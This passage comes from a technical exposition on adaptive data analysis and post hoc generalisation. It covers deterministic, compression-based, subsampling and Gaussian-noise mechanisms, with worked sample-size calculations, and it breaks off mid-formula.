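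### Deterministic mechanisms in general

At a fixed accuracy, rounding and splitting can each answer a number of queries roughly proportional to n, while mechanisms that add random noise can answer about n². Cohen and colleagues proved that no deterministic mechanism can match this. For every deterministic mechanism, there is a population on which an analyst with unlimited computing power can force an error above 0.1 within O(n log n) yes-or-no queries, with probability at least 9/10.

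The proof is easiest to follow for a natural mechanism, which receives only a query's values on the records in the sample. Let the population be uniform over N = 20n types of record, numbered from 1 to N. The analyst knows the mechanism's program, and because the program makes no random choices, the analyst can compute its answer on each of the Nⁿ possible samples. Each actual answer rules out the samples on which the mechanism would have answered differently.

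The analyst needs a query for which any correct answer rules out a large share of the remaining samples. To find one, the analyst makes a table with a row for each remaining sample and a column for each threshold query q₀, q₁, …, q_N. The query q_j is 1 on types 1 to j and 0 on all others, so its population value is j/N. Each cell holds the answer the mechanism would give to that query on that sample.

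If the mechanism is accurate to within 0.1, the answers are at most 0.1 in the first column and at least 0.9 in the last. They can't change much between neighbouring columns, because the queries q_{j−1} and q_j differ only on type j, and this difference can affect a natural mechanism's answer only if its sample contains that type. At the start, at most one sample in 20 does.

The analyst chooses the first column in which more than half the answers exceed 0.5. In the column before it, at least half the answers are 0.5 or less, and at most 5 per cent of the answers change between the two columns. So at least 45 per cent of the answers in the chosen column are 0.5 or less. The analyst asks the query for that column, and the mechanism's answer, whatever it is, rules out at least 45 per cent of the samples.

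In later rounds, some types may occur in most of the surviving samples, and the answers could jump from one column to the next. The analyst therefore sets every type that occurs in at least 80 per cent of the surviving samples to 1 in all columns. A sample has only n records, so there are at most 1.25n such types, and they make up at most a sixteenth of the population. The correct answer in the first column thus remains far below one half. Each remaining type is missing from more than a fifth of the surviving samples, so some query must either rule out at least a tenth of those samples or make the mechanism err.

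After at most log(Nⁿ) such queries, with the logarithm in base 10/9, only the true sample is left. For 1,000 records this is about 94,000 queries. The analyst then considers two queries, one that is 1 only on the types in the sample, with a population value of at most 0.05, and one that is 1 everywhere, with a population value of 1. A natural mechanism would give both the same answer, because both are 1 on every record in the sample. The analyst asks the query for which that answer would be wrong.

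This argument depends on the absence of randomness. A noisy answer rules out few samples, because many different samples could have produced it.

### From natural mechanisms to all deterministic ones

A general mechanism receives the full definition of the query, so its answer can depend on the query's values on types that are not in the sample. Neighbouring columns of the table may then differ in every row. Earlier proofs, which dealt with randomised mechanisms, solved this problem by encrypting the query's values and putting a secret key in each record, so that the mechanism could decrypt the values only on its own records. Cohen and colleagues explain that this fails here because changing one hidden value also changes its encrypted form, which the mechanism can use as a source of randomness. Its answer may therefore change even on samples that lack the corresponding record.

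They hide the real values among decoys. Each of the N types comes in M versions, of which only one, chosen at random, occurs in the population. The analyst gives the N real versions their values under the threshold query and sets all other values by coin flips. For a type that is not in its sample, the mechanism cannot determine which of the M values is the real one.

The key lemma applies to any function that turns M fair coin flips into d bits. For each flip, the output has one distribution when the flip is heads and another when it is tails. The total variation distance between these two distributions (the largest difference in the probability of any event) averages at most √(2d/M) over the M flips. If M is much larger than d, the output is therefore nearly independent of most individual flips.

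Cohen and colleagues apply the lemma to a list that records, for every sample without a given type, whether the mechanism's answer is below 0.5. Changing the real value for that type hardly affects the distribution of this list. The analyst can therefore choose the decoys of neighbouring queries jointly, so that the two lists are almost always identical. The columns again change slowly, at least in which answers are above or below 0.5, and the elimination of samples works as before.

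From the second round on, the earlier queries may have revealed something about which versions are real. The proof therefore uses a much larger M, which raises the number of possible records to 2 to the power O(n² log n). For 1,000 records, the explicit formula requires about 3.8 billion bits to describe one record. The first version of the paper, from July 2026, proved the result only for even larger sets of possible records, or with a source of random values that both the analyst and the mechanism could consult. Cohen and colleagues obtained the new proof with ChatGPT (Astra 6), then edited and verified it.

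The theorem doesn't hold on small domains. If the logarithm of the number of possible records is small enough compared with n, a deterministic mechanism can answer exponentially many queries, although it needs an impractical amount of computation. Dwork and colleagues gave such a mechanism in their 2015 paper, with a proof based on description length.

On large domains, rounding and splitting achieve close to the best growth rates possible for a deterministic mechanism, but the upper and lower bounds can still be far apart at a particular sample size. With 1,000 records, β = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, the description-length bound guarantees accuracy for about four adaptive queries answered with rounded averages, while the general attack may need 94,000 queries.

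The analyst in the theorem also depends on the mechanism. This is unavoidable because a randomised mechanism amounts to a random choice among deterministic ones. If a single analyst could defeat every deterministic mechanism in about n log n queries, it would also defeat every randomised one in about that many, but some randomised mechanisms remain accurate for about n² queries.

### Mechanisms with a few random bits

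The attack also works on mechanisms that use a limited number of random bits. If a mechanism uses b random bits, the analyst tracks every pair of a sample and a b-bit string. There are 2^b · Nⁿ pairs at the start, and eliminating them takes O(n log n + b) queries. A mechanism that answers about n² queries on large domains must therefore use about n² random bits, up to logarithmic factors, and roughly that many are known to be enough.

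All these attacks require the analyst to simulate the mechanism on every possible sample, and the example has 20,000 to the power 1,000 possible samples. Against analysts with realistic computing power, a deterministic mechanism can do as well as a randomised one. Specialists had long assumed this, and Cohen and colleagues prove it using a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. Cryptographers generally assume that such generators exist.

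The mechanism takes its short random string from the sample itself. It divides the first half of the sample into about √(n/2) blocks and gets one bit from each by comparing the block's two halves under a fixed ordering, such as alphabetical order. The bit is 1 if the block's first half comes earlier in that ordering and 0 if it comes later. Because the records are independent draws from the same population, swapping the two halves of a block gives an equally likely sample. The bits are therefore fair and independent for any population.

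This fails if nearly all the records are identical, because the two halves of a block may then be the same. When one type makes up at least 95 per cent of the records, the mechanism instead answers each query with its value on that type. With high probability the type also makes up at least 90 per cent of the population, so these answers are off by at most 0.1.

In all other cases, the mechanism stretches the extracted bits with a pseudorandom generator and uses them as noise when answering queries from the second half of the sample. It can answer about n² queries, as with true noise. If an efficient analyst could cause an error with the stretched bits but not with truly random ones, running that analyst against the mechanism would efficiently distinguish the two, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

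The guarantee is asymptotic, and the construction extracts few bits from samples of ordinary size. From 3,200 records it extracts 40, far fewer than cryptographers consider safe against exhaustive search. Cohen and colleagues think the number of bits extracted could be made proportional to n, but their proof does not need that many.

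## Publishing or answering from a small part of the sample

Rounding works by limiting how much each answer can reveal about the whole sample. Another approach is to reveal everything about a few records and nothing about the rest. If a hospital with 100,000 patient records publishes ten in full, those ten patients lose all their privacy, but the release satisfies post hoc generalisation, however the hospital chose the ten.

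### Ten records printed in full

Suppose first that the mechanism always prints the first m of the n records in the file, and that an analyst uses them to choose a query q. The other n − m records are independent of q, so they act as a fresh test set, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between the average of q on them and q(P).

A mechanism may also look at the whole sample before it decides which records to print, and then the choice itself carries information about the others. But there are at most n^m ways to choose m positions in order, so a union bound over all of them multiplies the failure probability by at most n^m. The printed records can shift the sample average by at most m/n. Except with probability β, the gap between q(S) and q(P) is thus at most

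α = m/n + √( (m · ln n + ln(2/β)) / 2(n − m) ).

For ten of 100,000 records and β = 0.05, this is 0.024. Cummings and colleagues prove the result with a different concentration inequality, which gives

α = √( 4m · ln(2n/β) / n ) + 8m · ln(2n/β) / n + m/n,

or 0.078 + 0.012 + 0.0001, about 0.090. Their version is looser here, but its first term shrinks if q has a small average on the unprinted records. For a query that is 0 on all of them, the gap is at most 0.012.

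Each published record adds ln n to the numerator regardless of its contents, so a complete genome adds no more than a blood group. A description-length bound, by contrast, grows with the number of bits in the output. On small samples α is still high, at 0.20 when ten of 1,000 records are published.

If the hospital always prints the first ten records, changing one of them always changes the output, so differential privacy holds only with δ = 1, which is no restriction. If it prints ten records chosen at random, differential privacy holds with ε = 0 and δ = 0.0001. Even with this small δ, every release exposes ten people completely, which is why privacy researchers usually ask for a δ far below 1/n.

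### Learners that keep a few examples

Some learning algorithms already work this way. Suppose a patient returns exactly when their haemoglobin is at or below an unknown cut-off. The hospital can find the highest value among the patients who returned and predict a return for every value at or below it. This rule labels the whole sample correctly, and the record with that highest value is enough to reconstruct the rule.

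Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced sample compression schemes in 1986. In such a scheme, one procedure selects a few labelled examples from the sample, and a second procedure, which sees only those examples, constructs a rule that fits the entire sample. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the smallest upright rectangle around all positive points in a plane. At most four points determine it, one for each side.

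The classical theory used compression to bound the rule's own errors. Cummings and colleagues noticed that the same proof covers anything an analyst derives from the rule, because that is also a function of the selected examples. With 1,000 patients and β = 0.05, the bound for printed records gives an α of 0.074 for the haemoglobin rule and 0.13 for a rectangle.

The haemoglobin rule's own error is much smaller. A fixed rule with a true error rate above 1 per cent has less than one chance in 20,000 of classifying all 999 other patients correctly. Any of the 1,000 records could determine the rule, so these chances add up to less than 5 per cent, and the rule's true error rate is at most 1 per cent on at least 95 per cent of samples.

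The method extends to every class of rules that is learnable in the standard sense, which means its VC dimension d is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of records that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds such as the haemoglobin rule and 4 for rectangles. For any such class, boosting yields a compression scheme that keeps about d log n examples, up to smaller logarithmic factors. Every learnable class therefore has a learner with post hoc generalisation and an error of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes at least 16d · ln d · ln³(n/β) records, or about two million for d = 10 and β = 0.05.

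A cruder method is to train on m random records and ignore the others. A larger m improves the rule but gives an analyst more to overfit to. For d = 10 and n = 100,000 records, ignoring constant factors, the two errors are equal when m is about 260. Each is then about 0.2, whereas √(d/n) is 0.01.

Learning theorists also wanted schemes whose size does not grow with n. For thirty years nobody knew whether every learnable class had one, until Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff constructed schemes of a size exponential in d. Cai and colleagues reduced the size to the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits, with a proof that an AI system running on Gemini 4 found autonomously. The gain for post hoc generalisation is limited, because the new schemes are smaller than the boosting ones only if n is roughly exponential in d.

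Their rule is a weighted vote among members of the class and may not belong to the class. Chernikov's *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2026) constructs schemes whose rule always belongs to the class, and their size is exponential in d. The original conjecture that a size proportional to d is enough remains open.

Compression learners also compose adaptively. If an analyst runs ten of them on one sample, choosing each based on earlier results, the combined set of selected examples determines all the results, so the bound for the total number of selected examples applies. Ten successive threshold rules on 100,000 patients, each determined by one record, have an α of 0.024. This argument covers only compression learners, and combining a small printed subset with certain masked releases can expose the whole sample.

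### Thresholds without privacy

The haemoglobin rule needs no more data if the laboratory measures to more decimal places, and it works even if the values are arbitrary real numbers. Private learners do not have this freedom. Mark Bun, Kobbi Nissim, Uri Stemmer and Salil Vadhan proved in 2015 that a differentially private learner for thresholds on a set X of possible values needs a sample size of at least the order of

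log*|X| / α,

where α is the error rate it aims for. The theorem applies to proper learners, which must output a threshold rule, with ε = 1/2, δ at most 1/(1500n²) and a failure probability of 1/8. The function log* counts how many times one has to take the logarithm (to base 2) before the result is at most 1.

This function grows extremely slowly. It is 5 for a million and still 5 for 2 to the power 65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, so the bound hardly matters for real measurements. But it has no finite value on an infinite set, so no private proper learner exists there. An algorithm can therefore learn thresholds on the real line with post hoc generalisation but not with differential privacy.

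*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) shows that allowing the learner to output other kinds of rule does not help. The proof uses Ramsey's theorem to find a large set of values on which the learner's output depends essentially only on the order of the sampled values. A private learner with n records that behaves this way on N values would yield a family of at least about N distributions, but the family can have only about 2^(n²) members. The log* appears in the bound because Ramsey's theorem guarantees a set of N values only if X is vastly larger than N. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) cites a private learner that nearly matches the bound for all classes of VC dimension 1.

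Short outputs cannot explain the safety of the haemoglobin rule either. If a proper learner can choose from only finitely many thresholds, there are two values that lie between the same neighbouring thresholds. If half the population has each value and the two true labels differ, every available rule is wrong half the time, because it gives both values the same label.

Low mutual information between sample and output also fails as an explanation. According to *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017), a proper threshold learner that fits its sample must reveal at least on the order of log log N bits of information about it when there are N possible values. This amount grows without limit as N increases, while the bound for printed records stays the same.

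### Perfect generalisation

At the other extreme is a property that Cummings and colleagues call perfect generalisation. It compares the mechanism with a simulator, an algorithm that may know P but never sees the sample. For every population P there must be a simulator Sim such that, with probability at least 1 − ζ over the draw of S, every set O of outputs satisfies

Pr[ M(S) ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ Sim ∈ O ] + δ  and  Pr[ Sim ∈ O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(S) ∈ O ] + δ.

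Differential privacy hides each individual patient, whereas perfect generalisation hides the sample as a whole. Perfect generalisation would therefore suit a hospital that does not want to disclose how its patients happen to differ from the population.

Perfect generalisation implies post hoc generalisation with almost no loss. An analyst who received the simulator's output would choose a query independently of S, so Hoeffding's inequality would apply. Switching to the real output makes a misleading query at most e^ε times as likely, plus δ, except on a share ζ of samples. The failure probability is therefore at most

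ζ + δ + 2e^ε · exp(−2α²n).

With 1,000 records, ε = 0.1, ζ + δ = 0.01 and a total failure probability of 0.05, α is 0.045, compared with 0.043 for a query fixed in advance.

The converse is false. A mechanism that reports only whether more than half of the patients returned has just two possible outputs, so it satisfies post hoc generalisation. But if the population is evenly divided, about half of all samples give each answer, and no simulator can imitate both.

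Differential privacy lies between the two. A private mechanism satisfies post hoc generalisation with an α of order ε and a β of order δ/ε, provided that n is at least of order ln(1/δ)/ε². The step from privacy up to perfect generalisation is much more expensive. If a mechanism has R possible outputs and satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, Cummings and colleagues show that it also satisfies perfect generalisation, but with ε replaced by

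ε · √( 2n · ln(2R/ζ) ).

For 1,000 records, two outputs, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, the new value is 9.4, which allows one probability to be more than 10,000 times another.

The factor √n is unavoidable. The numbers of heads in two series of n coin tosses typically differ by about √n, and differential privacy lets a probability change by a factor of e^ε for each record that differs. A mechanism that adds Laplace noise to the share of heads and reports whether the result exceeds one half has a dependence of this size.

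In the other direction, a perfectly generalising mechanism is not always private. It may behave differently on one particular sample whose first half is all 1s and whose second half is all 0s, because such a sample practically never occurs, but privacy has to hold on that sample too. Drawing n records from the sample with replacement and running the mechanism on those makes it differentially private with parameters 4ε and 16δ + 2ζ, and a learner modified this way keeps its accuracy up to constant factors. Perfect generalisation therefore implies privacy at the level of tasks more than of individual algorithms, and the lower bound for private threshold learning also applies to perfect generalisation.

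Perfect generalisation is achievable for finite classes, but it needs a large sample. The learner picks a rule at random, giving higher probability to rules that make fewer errors on the sample. For a choice among 2,000 ready-made classifiers, with an excess error of at most 0.1, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.05, the theorem requires about 3.5 million records.

*Stability is Stable* (2023) introduces a one-way version that keeps only the first of the two inequalities, the only one used in the argument for post hoc generalisation. The paper uses this version to connect perfect generalisation with replicability. An algorithm is replicable if it usually gives the same output on two independent samples when it makes the same random choices.

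### A few bits from random records

A mechanism that prints whole records can afford at most about n/ln n of them. It can consult random records about n² times if each consultation releases only a bit or so, as Blanc (2023), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved. The mechanism for a statistical query q has three steps:

1. Draw one record x at random from the full sample.
2. Cast a vote, which is 1 with probability q(x) and 0 otherwise.
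3. Repeat this v times and return the share of votes equal to 1.

For a yes-or-no query, the vote is the value of q on the drawn record. With v = 1,000, the answer has a standard deviation of at most 0.016 around the exact sample average, and the mechanism adds no further noise.

The guarantee has an accuracy parameter τ. Suppose v is of order ln(k/β)/τ² and the sample size n is of order

√( k · ln(k/β) · ln(1/β) ) / τ².

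Then, with probability at least 1 − β, each of the k adaptive answers is within max(τσ, τ²) of q(P), where σ = √(q(P)(1 − q(P))). At a fixed accuracy, n records support about n² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The error is also smaller for rare events. If 1 per cent of patients have a condition, σ is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 if half of them have it.

The result extends beyond averages to any query that takes w randomly drawn records and returns one of r possible answers, such as "train a small model on these 50 patients and report which of two treatments it ranks higher". Suitable noise is hard to design for categorical answers like these. A sample size of order w · √(kr) is enough for k such queries, whereas using a fresh batch for each query requires wk records.

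Behind these results is a bound on the mutual information between the sample and all the answers. If each query takes w records and has r possible results, k queries reveal at most

4k · w · (r − 1) / n.

Suppose the hospital answers 10,000 queries from its 100,000 records, with 1,000 votes each. Each vote counts as a separate query with w = 1 and r = 2, so the information is at most 400. Xu and Raginsky's bound then limits the expected absolute gap to at most 0.045 for any query that an analyst derives from the answers. If the hospital instead split its records evenly among the queries, each query would get ten records.

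### Why the usual privacy argument fails here

Differential privacy gives a much weaker result for this mechanism. Suppose a query is 0 on every record of one sample, and a second sample differs only in one record, on which the query is 1. A vote is always 0 on the first sample and is 1 with probability 1/n on the second. The definition therefore requires δ to be at least 1/n, whatever ε is, and the standard analysis then covers only about n votes.

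Blanc instead measures how much a vote's distribution changes, on average, when a random record is removed from the sample. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how easily one can tell two distributions apart. If about half the records have the value 1, removing any one of them shifts the probability of a vote by about 1/n, and the divergence is of order 1/n². If exactly one record has the value 1, removing it causes a much larger divergence, of order 1/n up to a logarithmic factor. But a random removal picks that record with probability 1/n, so the average is again about 1/n². The average divergences from adaptive queries add up, which allows about n² votes.

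The final proof removes a random half of the sample instead of one record, which saves a factor of log n. The records are drawn independently from P, but answers can make them dependent on one another. In principle, this dependence could approach the extreme case where the sample can only be all 0s or all 1s, and a single vote would reveal all of it. The proof therefore tracks how uncertain one half of the sample remains to somebody who knows the other half. Each vote can lower this uncertainty only slightly, even when the records have become dependent, and the total decrease limits the mutual information.

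A bound on information alone still permits rare, large errors. For queries that use one record at a time, Blanc excludes them by dividing the sample, in the proof only, into equal groups. Drawing a random record is the same as choosing a random group and then a record from it. If the whole sample is misleading for some query, many of the groups probably are as well. A direct product theorem shows that the groups are no more likely to fail together than if they were independent, so the failure probability falls exponentially with their number. This gives post hoc generalisation for any query chosen from B votes, with

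α of order √( ln(1/β) · (B/n² + 1/n) ).

As long as the total number of votes is at most about n, choosing queries adaptively adds little to the ordinary sampling error. It is not known whether a bound with such small failure probabilities also holds for queries on several records at a time, but grouping the records into blocks beforehand avoids the problem.

### Subsampling as a source of noise

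Earlier mechanisms had combined subsampling with Laplace noise to save computing time, and even the conference version of Blanc's paper occasionally replaced a vote with a random one to obtain the best bound. The revised analysis made this unnecessary. Randomness is still needed, but the random choice of records serves the same purpose as added noise. Cohen and colleagues cite Blanc's result to show that about n² random bits are enough, which nearly matches their lower bound.

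Blanc points out that many algorithms, including stochastic gradient descent, already draw random subsamples and could get the guarantee with no extra work, but this depends on what they release. The information bound grows with the number of possible results, not with its logarithm, so a single 32-bit number adds as much to the bound as about four billion single-bit votes. An analyst who wants the guarantee for a training run has to reduce each released result to a few categories or assemble it from single-bit votes.

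## Answers with Gaussian noise

Drawing votes from random records blurs each answer a little. A mechanism can get the same effect more directly by computing the exact sample average and adding random noise. The Gaussian mechanism answers every query q with

a = q(S) + Z,

where Z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each answer is slightly worse than the exact average, but the mechanism stays accurate for many more adaptive queries.

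### What noise does to the majority vote

Suppose an analyst runs the majority-vote attack on 100,000 records with 100,000 random features. With exact averages, the gap between sample and population is again 0.29. If the mechanism adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, the gap falls to 0.05. The share of records on which a feature agrees with the label differs from one half by 0.0013 on average, and the noise is usually larger than this difference. The analyst therefore chooses the wrong sign for about 45 per cent of the features, and the vote is right on 55 per cent of the sample. The noise adds an average error of 0.008 to each answer, and even the largest of the 100,000 noise terms is usually below 0.05.

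The analyst could ask about each feature 40 times and average the answers, which would reduce the noise to the size of the signal. But 100,000 queries would then cover only 2,500 features, and the gap would be about 0.04.

The noise works against other attacks for the same reason. A single record can shift a sample average by at most 1/n, which here is 0.00001, or a thousandth of σ. An answer therefore has almost the same distribution whether or not a particular record is in the sample, as differential privacy requires. However, an analyst can weaken this protection by combining many answers.

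### Privacy loss over many answers

Let S and S′ be two samples that differ in one record. The privacy loss of an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability density under S to that under S′. If the two sample averages differ by 1/n and the answer is computed from S, this loss is normally distributed, with mean 1/(2n²σ²) and standard deviation 1/(nσ). In the example, this standard deviation is 0.001.

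The losses of successive answers add up. An adaptive analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, but the noise is new every time, so the same limits apply to each answer's loss whatever came before. Some answers make S look more likely and others S′, so most of the losses cancel. After k answers, the total loss has a mean of at most k/(2n²σ²) and a standard deviation of about √k/(nσ). For 100,000 queries the standard deviation is 0.32, whereas the losses would add up to about 100 if they all had the same sign.

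Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke turned this into a statement about differential privacy in 2016. With ρ = k/(2n²σ²), the k answers together are (ε, δ)-differentially private for every δ between 0 and 1, where

ε = ρ + 2 · √( ρ · ln( √(πρ) / δ ) ).

The sample size follows from two requirements. The noise must be at most of order α, and so must the gap between q(S) and q(P). Transfer theorems show that this gap is of order ε, which is roughly √k/(nσ). Setting both σ and √k/(nσ) to about α gives

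n ≈ √k / α².

Answering k adaptive queries to within error α takes about √k/α² records with Gaussian noise and about k/α² with exact averages. For 10,000 queries and α = 0.1, that is 10,000 and one million records respectively, before constants and logarithmic factors. For a fixed α, no mechanism can improve on the √k growth in general.

### From average gaps to rare ones

McSherry's observation, that privacy limits the average gap, rests on swapping one record xᵢ for a fresh one. The exact bound comes from applying the definition of privacy to the event that q(xᵢ) exceeds a number z, and then integrating over z from 0 to 1:

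expected value of q(xᵢ) ≤ e^ε · (expected value of q(P)) + δ.

Since q(P) is at most 1, the right-hand side exceeds the expected value of q(P) by at most e^ε − 1 + δ.

Dwork and colleagues bounded the moments of q(S), the expected values of its powers, to rule out rare large gaps. A high power magnifies large values, so limiting its expectation makes large values rare. But the m-th power of an average expands into products over m records, so the proof has to swap m records instead of one, and the allowance δ must be of order (β/k)^(1/α), or about 10⁻⁵³ for α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The resulting sample size was of order √k/α^2.5.

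### The monitor argument

Bassily and colleagues removed the extra factor by letting the monitor, their imaginary analyst who knows P, watch many independent runs.

Suppose a mechanism is private and has sample accuracy, but some answer is off by more than α from its population value with probability above β. The proof derives a contradiction in five steps:

1. Draw T = 1/β independent samples (rounded down) and let the analyst and the mechanism play the full game on each.
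2. The monitor looks at all kT answers and outputs the query whose answer is furthest from its population value, together with the number of the sample it came from. It reverses the query's sign where necessary, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.
3. The monitor is as private as a single run. Changing one record affects only one of the samples, and everything the monitor does afterwards is post-processing.
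4. The swap argument therefore applies to the monitor's output. The average gap between the query's population value and its average on the indicated sample is at most e^ε − 1 + Tδ, up to a factor of 2. The number of runs multiplies δ but leaves ε unchanged.
5. If a single run fails with probability above β, at least one of the T runs fails with probability above one half. The monitor's answer then has an expected population error above α/2. Sample accuracy keeps the answer close to the sample average, so most of this error must be a gap between sample and population, which contradicts step 4.

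With β = 0.05, for example, there are 20 runs, and the probability that at least one fails is above 0.64. The proof requires ε = α/64, δ = αβ/32 and answers within α/8 of the sample averages, except with probability αβ/16. Step 4 then limits the average gap to at most α/8, but step 5 requires it to be at least α/4.

The main improvement is that the required δ is now of order αβ and no longer depends on k. For the Gaussian mechanism, this gives a sample size of order √k/α², up to logarithmic factors.

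A variant of the proof gives post hoc generalisation directly, for mechanisms that output a query without any answer. Here the monitor has to consult the samples to find a large gap. It chooses among the runs at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the gap, which keeps the choice private at the cost of another ε. For ε below 1/3, δ below ε/4 and n at least ln(4ε/δ)/ε², the result is

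Pr[ |q(S) − q(P)| ≥ 18ε ] < δ/ε.

Setting ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.00025 gives α = 0.09 and β = 0.05 for samples of at least about 175,000 records.

Beyond averages, these theorems apply to any statistic that changes by at most 1/n when one record changes, such as the error rate of the best decision tree of a given size. They also cover queries that ask for the parameters with the smallest loss. A transfer theorem requires only privacy and sample accuracy, so it applies to other mechanisms besides the Gaussian one. When the set X of possible records is known and finite, a method called private multiplicative weights keeps an estimate of the whole distribution and corrects it only when a query reveals an error. It needs about √(log |X|) · log k/α³ records, so the number of queries can be exponential in n, but its running time grows with |X|. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) extends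 the guarantees to datasets that gain records during the analysis.

### Drawing the sample again after the transcript

The monitor argument gives the best possible growth rates, but its constants are large. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a proof without the monitor.

Let π be the finished transcript of queries and answers. Someone who knows P and reads π can work out the posterior distribution of the sample, which is how likely each possible sample is given π. Now suppose that, after the interaction ends, we discard the real sample S and draw a new one, S′, from this posterior.

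The pair (S′, π) has the same distribution as (S, π). As an analogy, suppose someone rolls a die, announces whether the number is even or odd, and then rolls again until the result matches the announcement. The final number and the announcement have the same joint distribution as the first number and the announcement. So if the mechanism's answers are usually close to the averages on S, they are also usually close to the averages on S′, even though the mechanism fixed its answers before S′ was drawn.

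For each query qⱼ in the transcript, let q̄ⱼ be its posterior mean, the expected value of qⱼ(S′) given π. The proof bounds the distance from the answer aⱼ to q̄ⱼ, then the distance from q̄ⱼ to qⱼ(P).

**Answers lie near posterior means.** This half of the proof does not use privacy. Suppose the mechanism's answers lie between 0 and 1 and are all within α₀ of the sample averages, except with probability β₀. Take a transcript in which some answer a exceeds its posterior mean by more than α₀ + c, for some c > 0. The average of a − q(S′) − α₀ over the new sample is then greater than c. Since this quantity is at most 1, it is positive with probability greater than c, and whenever it is positive the sample error exceeds α₀. Sample errors that large have total probability at most β₀, so such transcripts have probability at most β₀/c. The same reasoning applies to answers that are too low, and the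 two cases together still have probability at most β₀/c.

**Posterior means lie near population values.** Suppose first that δ = 0. Choose one record of the sample at random. By Bayes' rule, the transcript changes the probability that this record is x by the factor

Pr[ π | the record is x ] / Pr[ π ].

By the definition of privacy, this factor lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every x and every transcript. A posterior mean is a weighted average of the query's values, and each weight has changed by at most this factor, so the posterior mean differs from q(P) by at most e^ε − 1.

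If δ is positive, a few transcripts can reveal more. Call a transcript bad if it contains a query whose posterior mean exceeds its population value by more than e^ε − 1 + 2d, for some d > 0, and let p be the probability of a bad transcript. Consider the event that the transcript is bad and the chosen record is of a type that the transcript has made more likely. This event is more probable for the real record than for an independent draw from P, by more than (e^ε − 1 + 2d) · p. Privacy limits the same difference to (e^ε − 1) · p + δ. Hence 2dp < δ, so p < δ/(2d). The same bound holds for posterior means that are too low, so the total probability is at most δ/d.

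Adding the two distances gives the transfer theorem of Jung and colleagues. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and its answers are within α₀ of the sample averages except with probability β₀, then for all positive c and d,

Pr[ |aⱼ − qⱼ(P)| > α₀ + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d for some j ] ≤ β₀/c + δ/d.

The theorem and sample accuracy together also imply post hoc generalisation for any query derived from the transcript, because the analyst can submit that query in one more round.

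With Gaussian noise, dividing β₀ and δ by small numbers loosens the bound only slightly, because large deviations are rare. For 10,000 queries, reducing β₀ from 0.05 to 0.000045 raises the necessary allowance for noise from 4.6 to 5.9 standard deviations. When δ = 0, the division is unnecessary, since the sample average under the posterior is concentrated around its mean. Jung and colleagues could extend that argument to positive δ only by dividing δ by n, which gave a worse bound overall.

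### How many records this takes

For the Gaussian mechanism, Jung and colleagues set β₀ = δ and c = d = 2δ/β. The guaranteed error is then

α = zσ + (e^ε − 1) + 6δ/β,

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability δ/k. The value of ε follows from k, n, σ and δ by the formula of Bun and Steinke. More noise increases the first term and reduces the second, so one looks for the σ and δ that minimise the sum.

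Suppose an analyst wants 10,000 adaptive answers with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The best choice is roughly σ = 0.0082 and δ = 0.000045, which requires about 920,000 records. The noise accounts for 0.048 of the permitted error, privacy for 0.047 and the last term for 0.005. Splitting the sample into a fresh part for each query would require 645 records per query, or 6.45 million in total. If the analyst had fixed all the queries in advance, a single set of 645 records would have been enough.

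The next table repeats this calculation for other numbers of queries. The figures for rounded averages come from the description-length bound, with each average rounded to the nearest fortieth, which is close to the best choice at this accuracy.

| Adaptive queries | Gaussian noise | A fresh part for each query | Rounded averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79,500 | 41,500 | 24,500 |
| 1,000 | 272,000 | 530,000 | 243,000 |
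| 10,000 | 920,000 | 6.45 million | 2.4 million |
| 100,000 | 3.1 million | 76 million | 24 million |

Gaussian noise overtakes splitting at about 310 queries and 146,000 records, but it overtakes rounding only at about 1,300 queries and 310,000 records.

Jung and colleagues plot the number of queries against the size of the dataset for the same α and β, with splitting as the baseline. They also include the original bound of Dwork and colleagues and a version of the monitor bound from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, with numerically optimised constants. Both older bounds beat splitting only on enormous datasets. With the unoptimised constants that Bassily and colleagues state, 10,000 queries would need about 55 million records, and noise would beat splitting only at about half a million queries. The resampling proof changes only constants, but at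 realistic dataset sizes it improves the bound more than the earlier move from moments to the monitor did.

Noise with a proven guarantee is therefore an option for a national health register or a large online platform that expects thousands of queries. It is of no use to a hospital with 1,000 records, where the best error the theorem guarantees for ten queries is about 0.48, compared with 0.17 for splitting. The operator also has to choose σ in advance, which means setting a limit on the number of queries.

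These figures are for the worst-case population and analyst. The resampling proof suggests that ordinary analysts may do better partly because they may choose queries whose posterior means stay closer to the population values than privacy alone guarantees.

### Accurate answers that do not follow the sample

The 2019 theorem is still a standard way to derive accuracy from privacy, and recent progress has come mostly from better mechanisms. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) combines a transfer theorem with a new private mechanism for yes-or-no queries. The mechanism's error is of order √(γ₂/n), up to logarithmic factors, where γ₂ measures the complexity of the table of all the queries' values. γ₂ is 1 if the analyst keeps asking the same query and never more than √k, so the error is never much worse than with Gaussian noise and can be far smaller when the queries are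 similar.

A larger improvement comes from giving up sample accuracy. The Gaussian mechanism needs an ε of order α because its answers follow q(S), which can differ from q(P) by about ε. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved that a mechanism can correct this difference. Theirs answers k adaptive queries from a sample of order

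√k/α + 1/α²,

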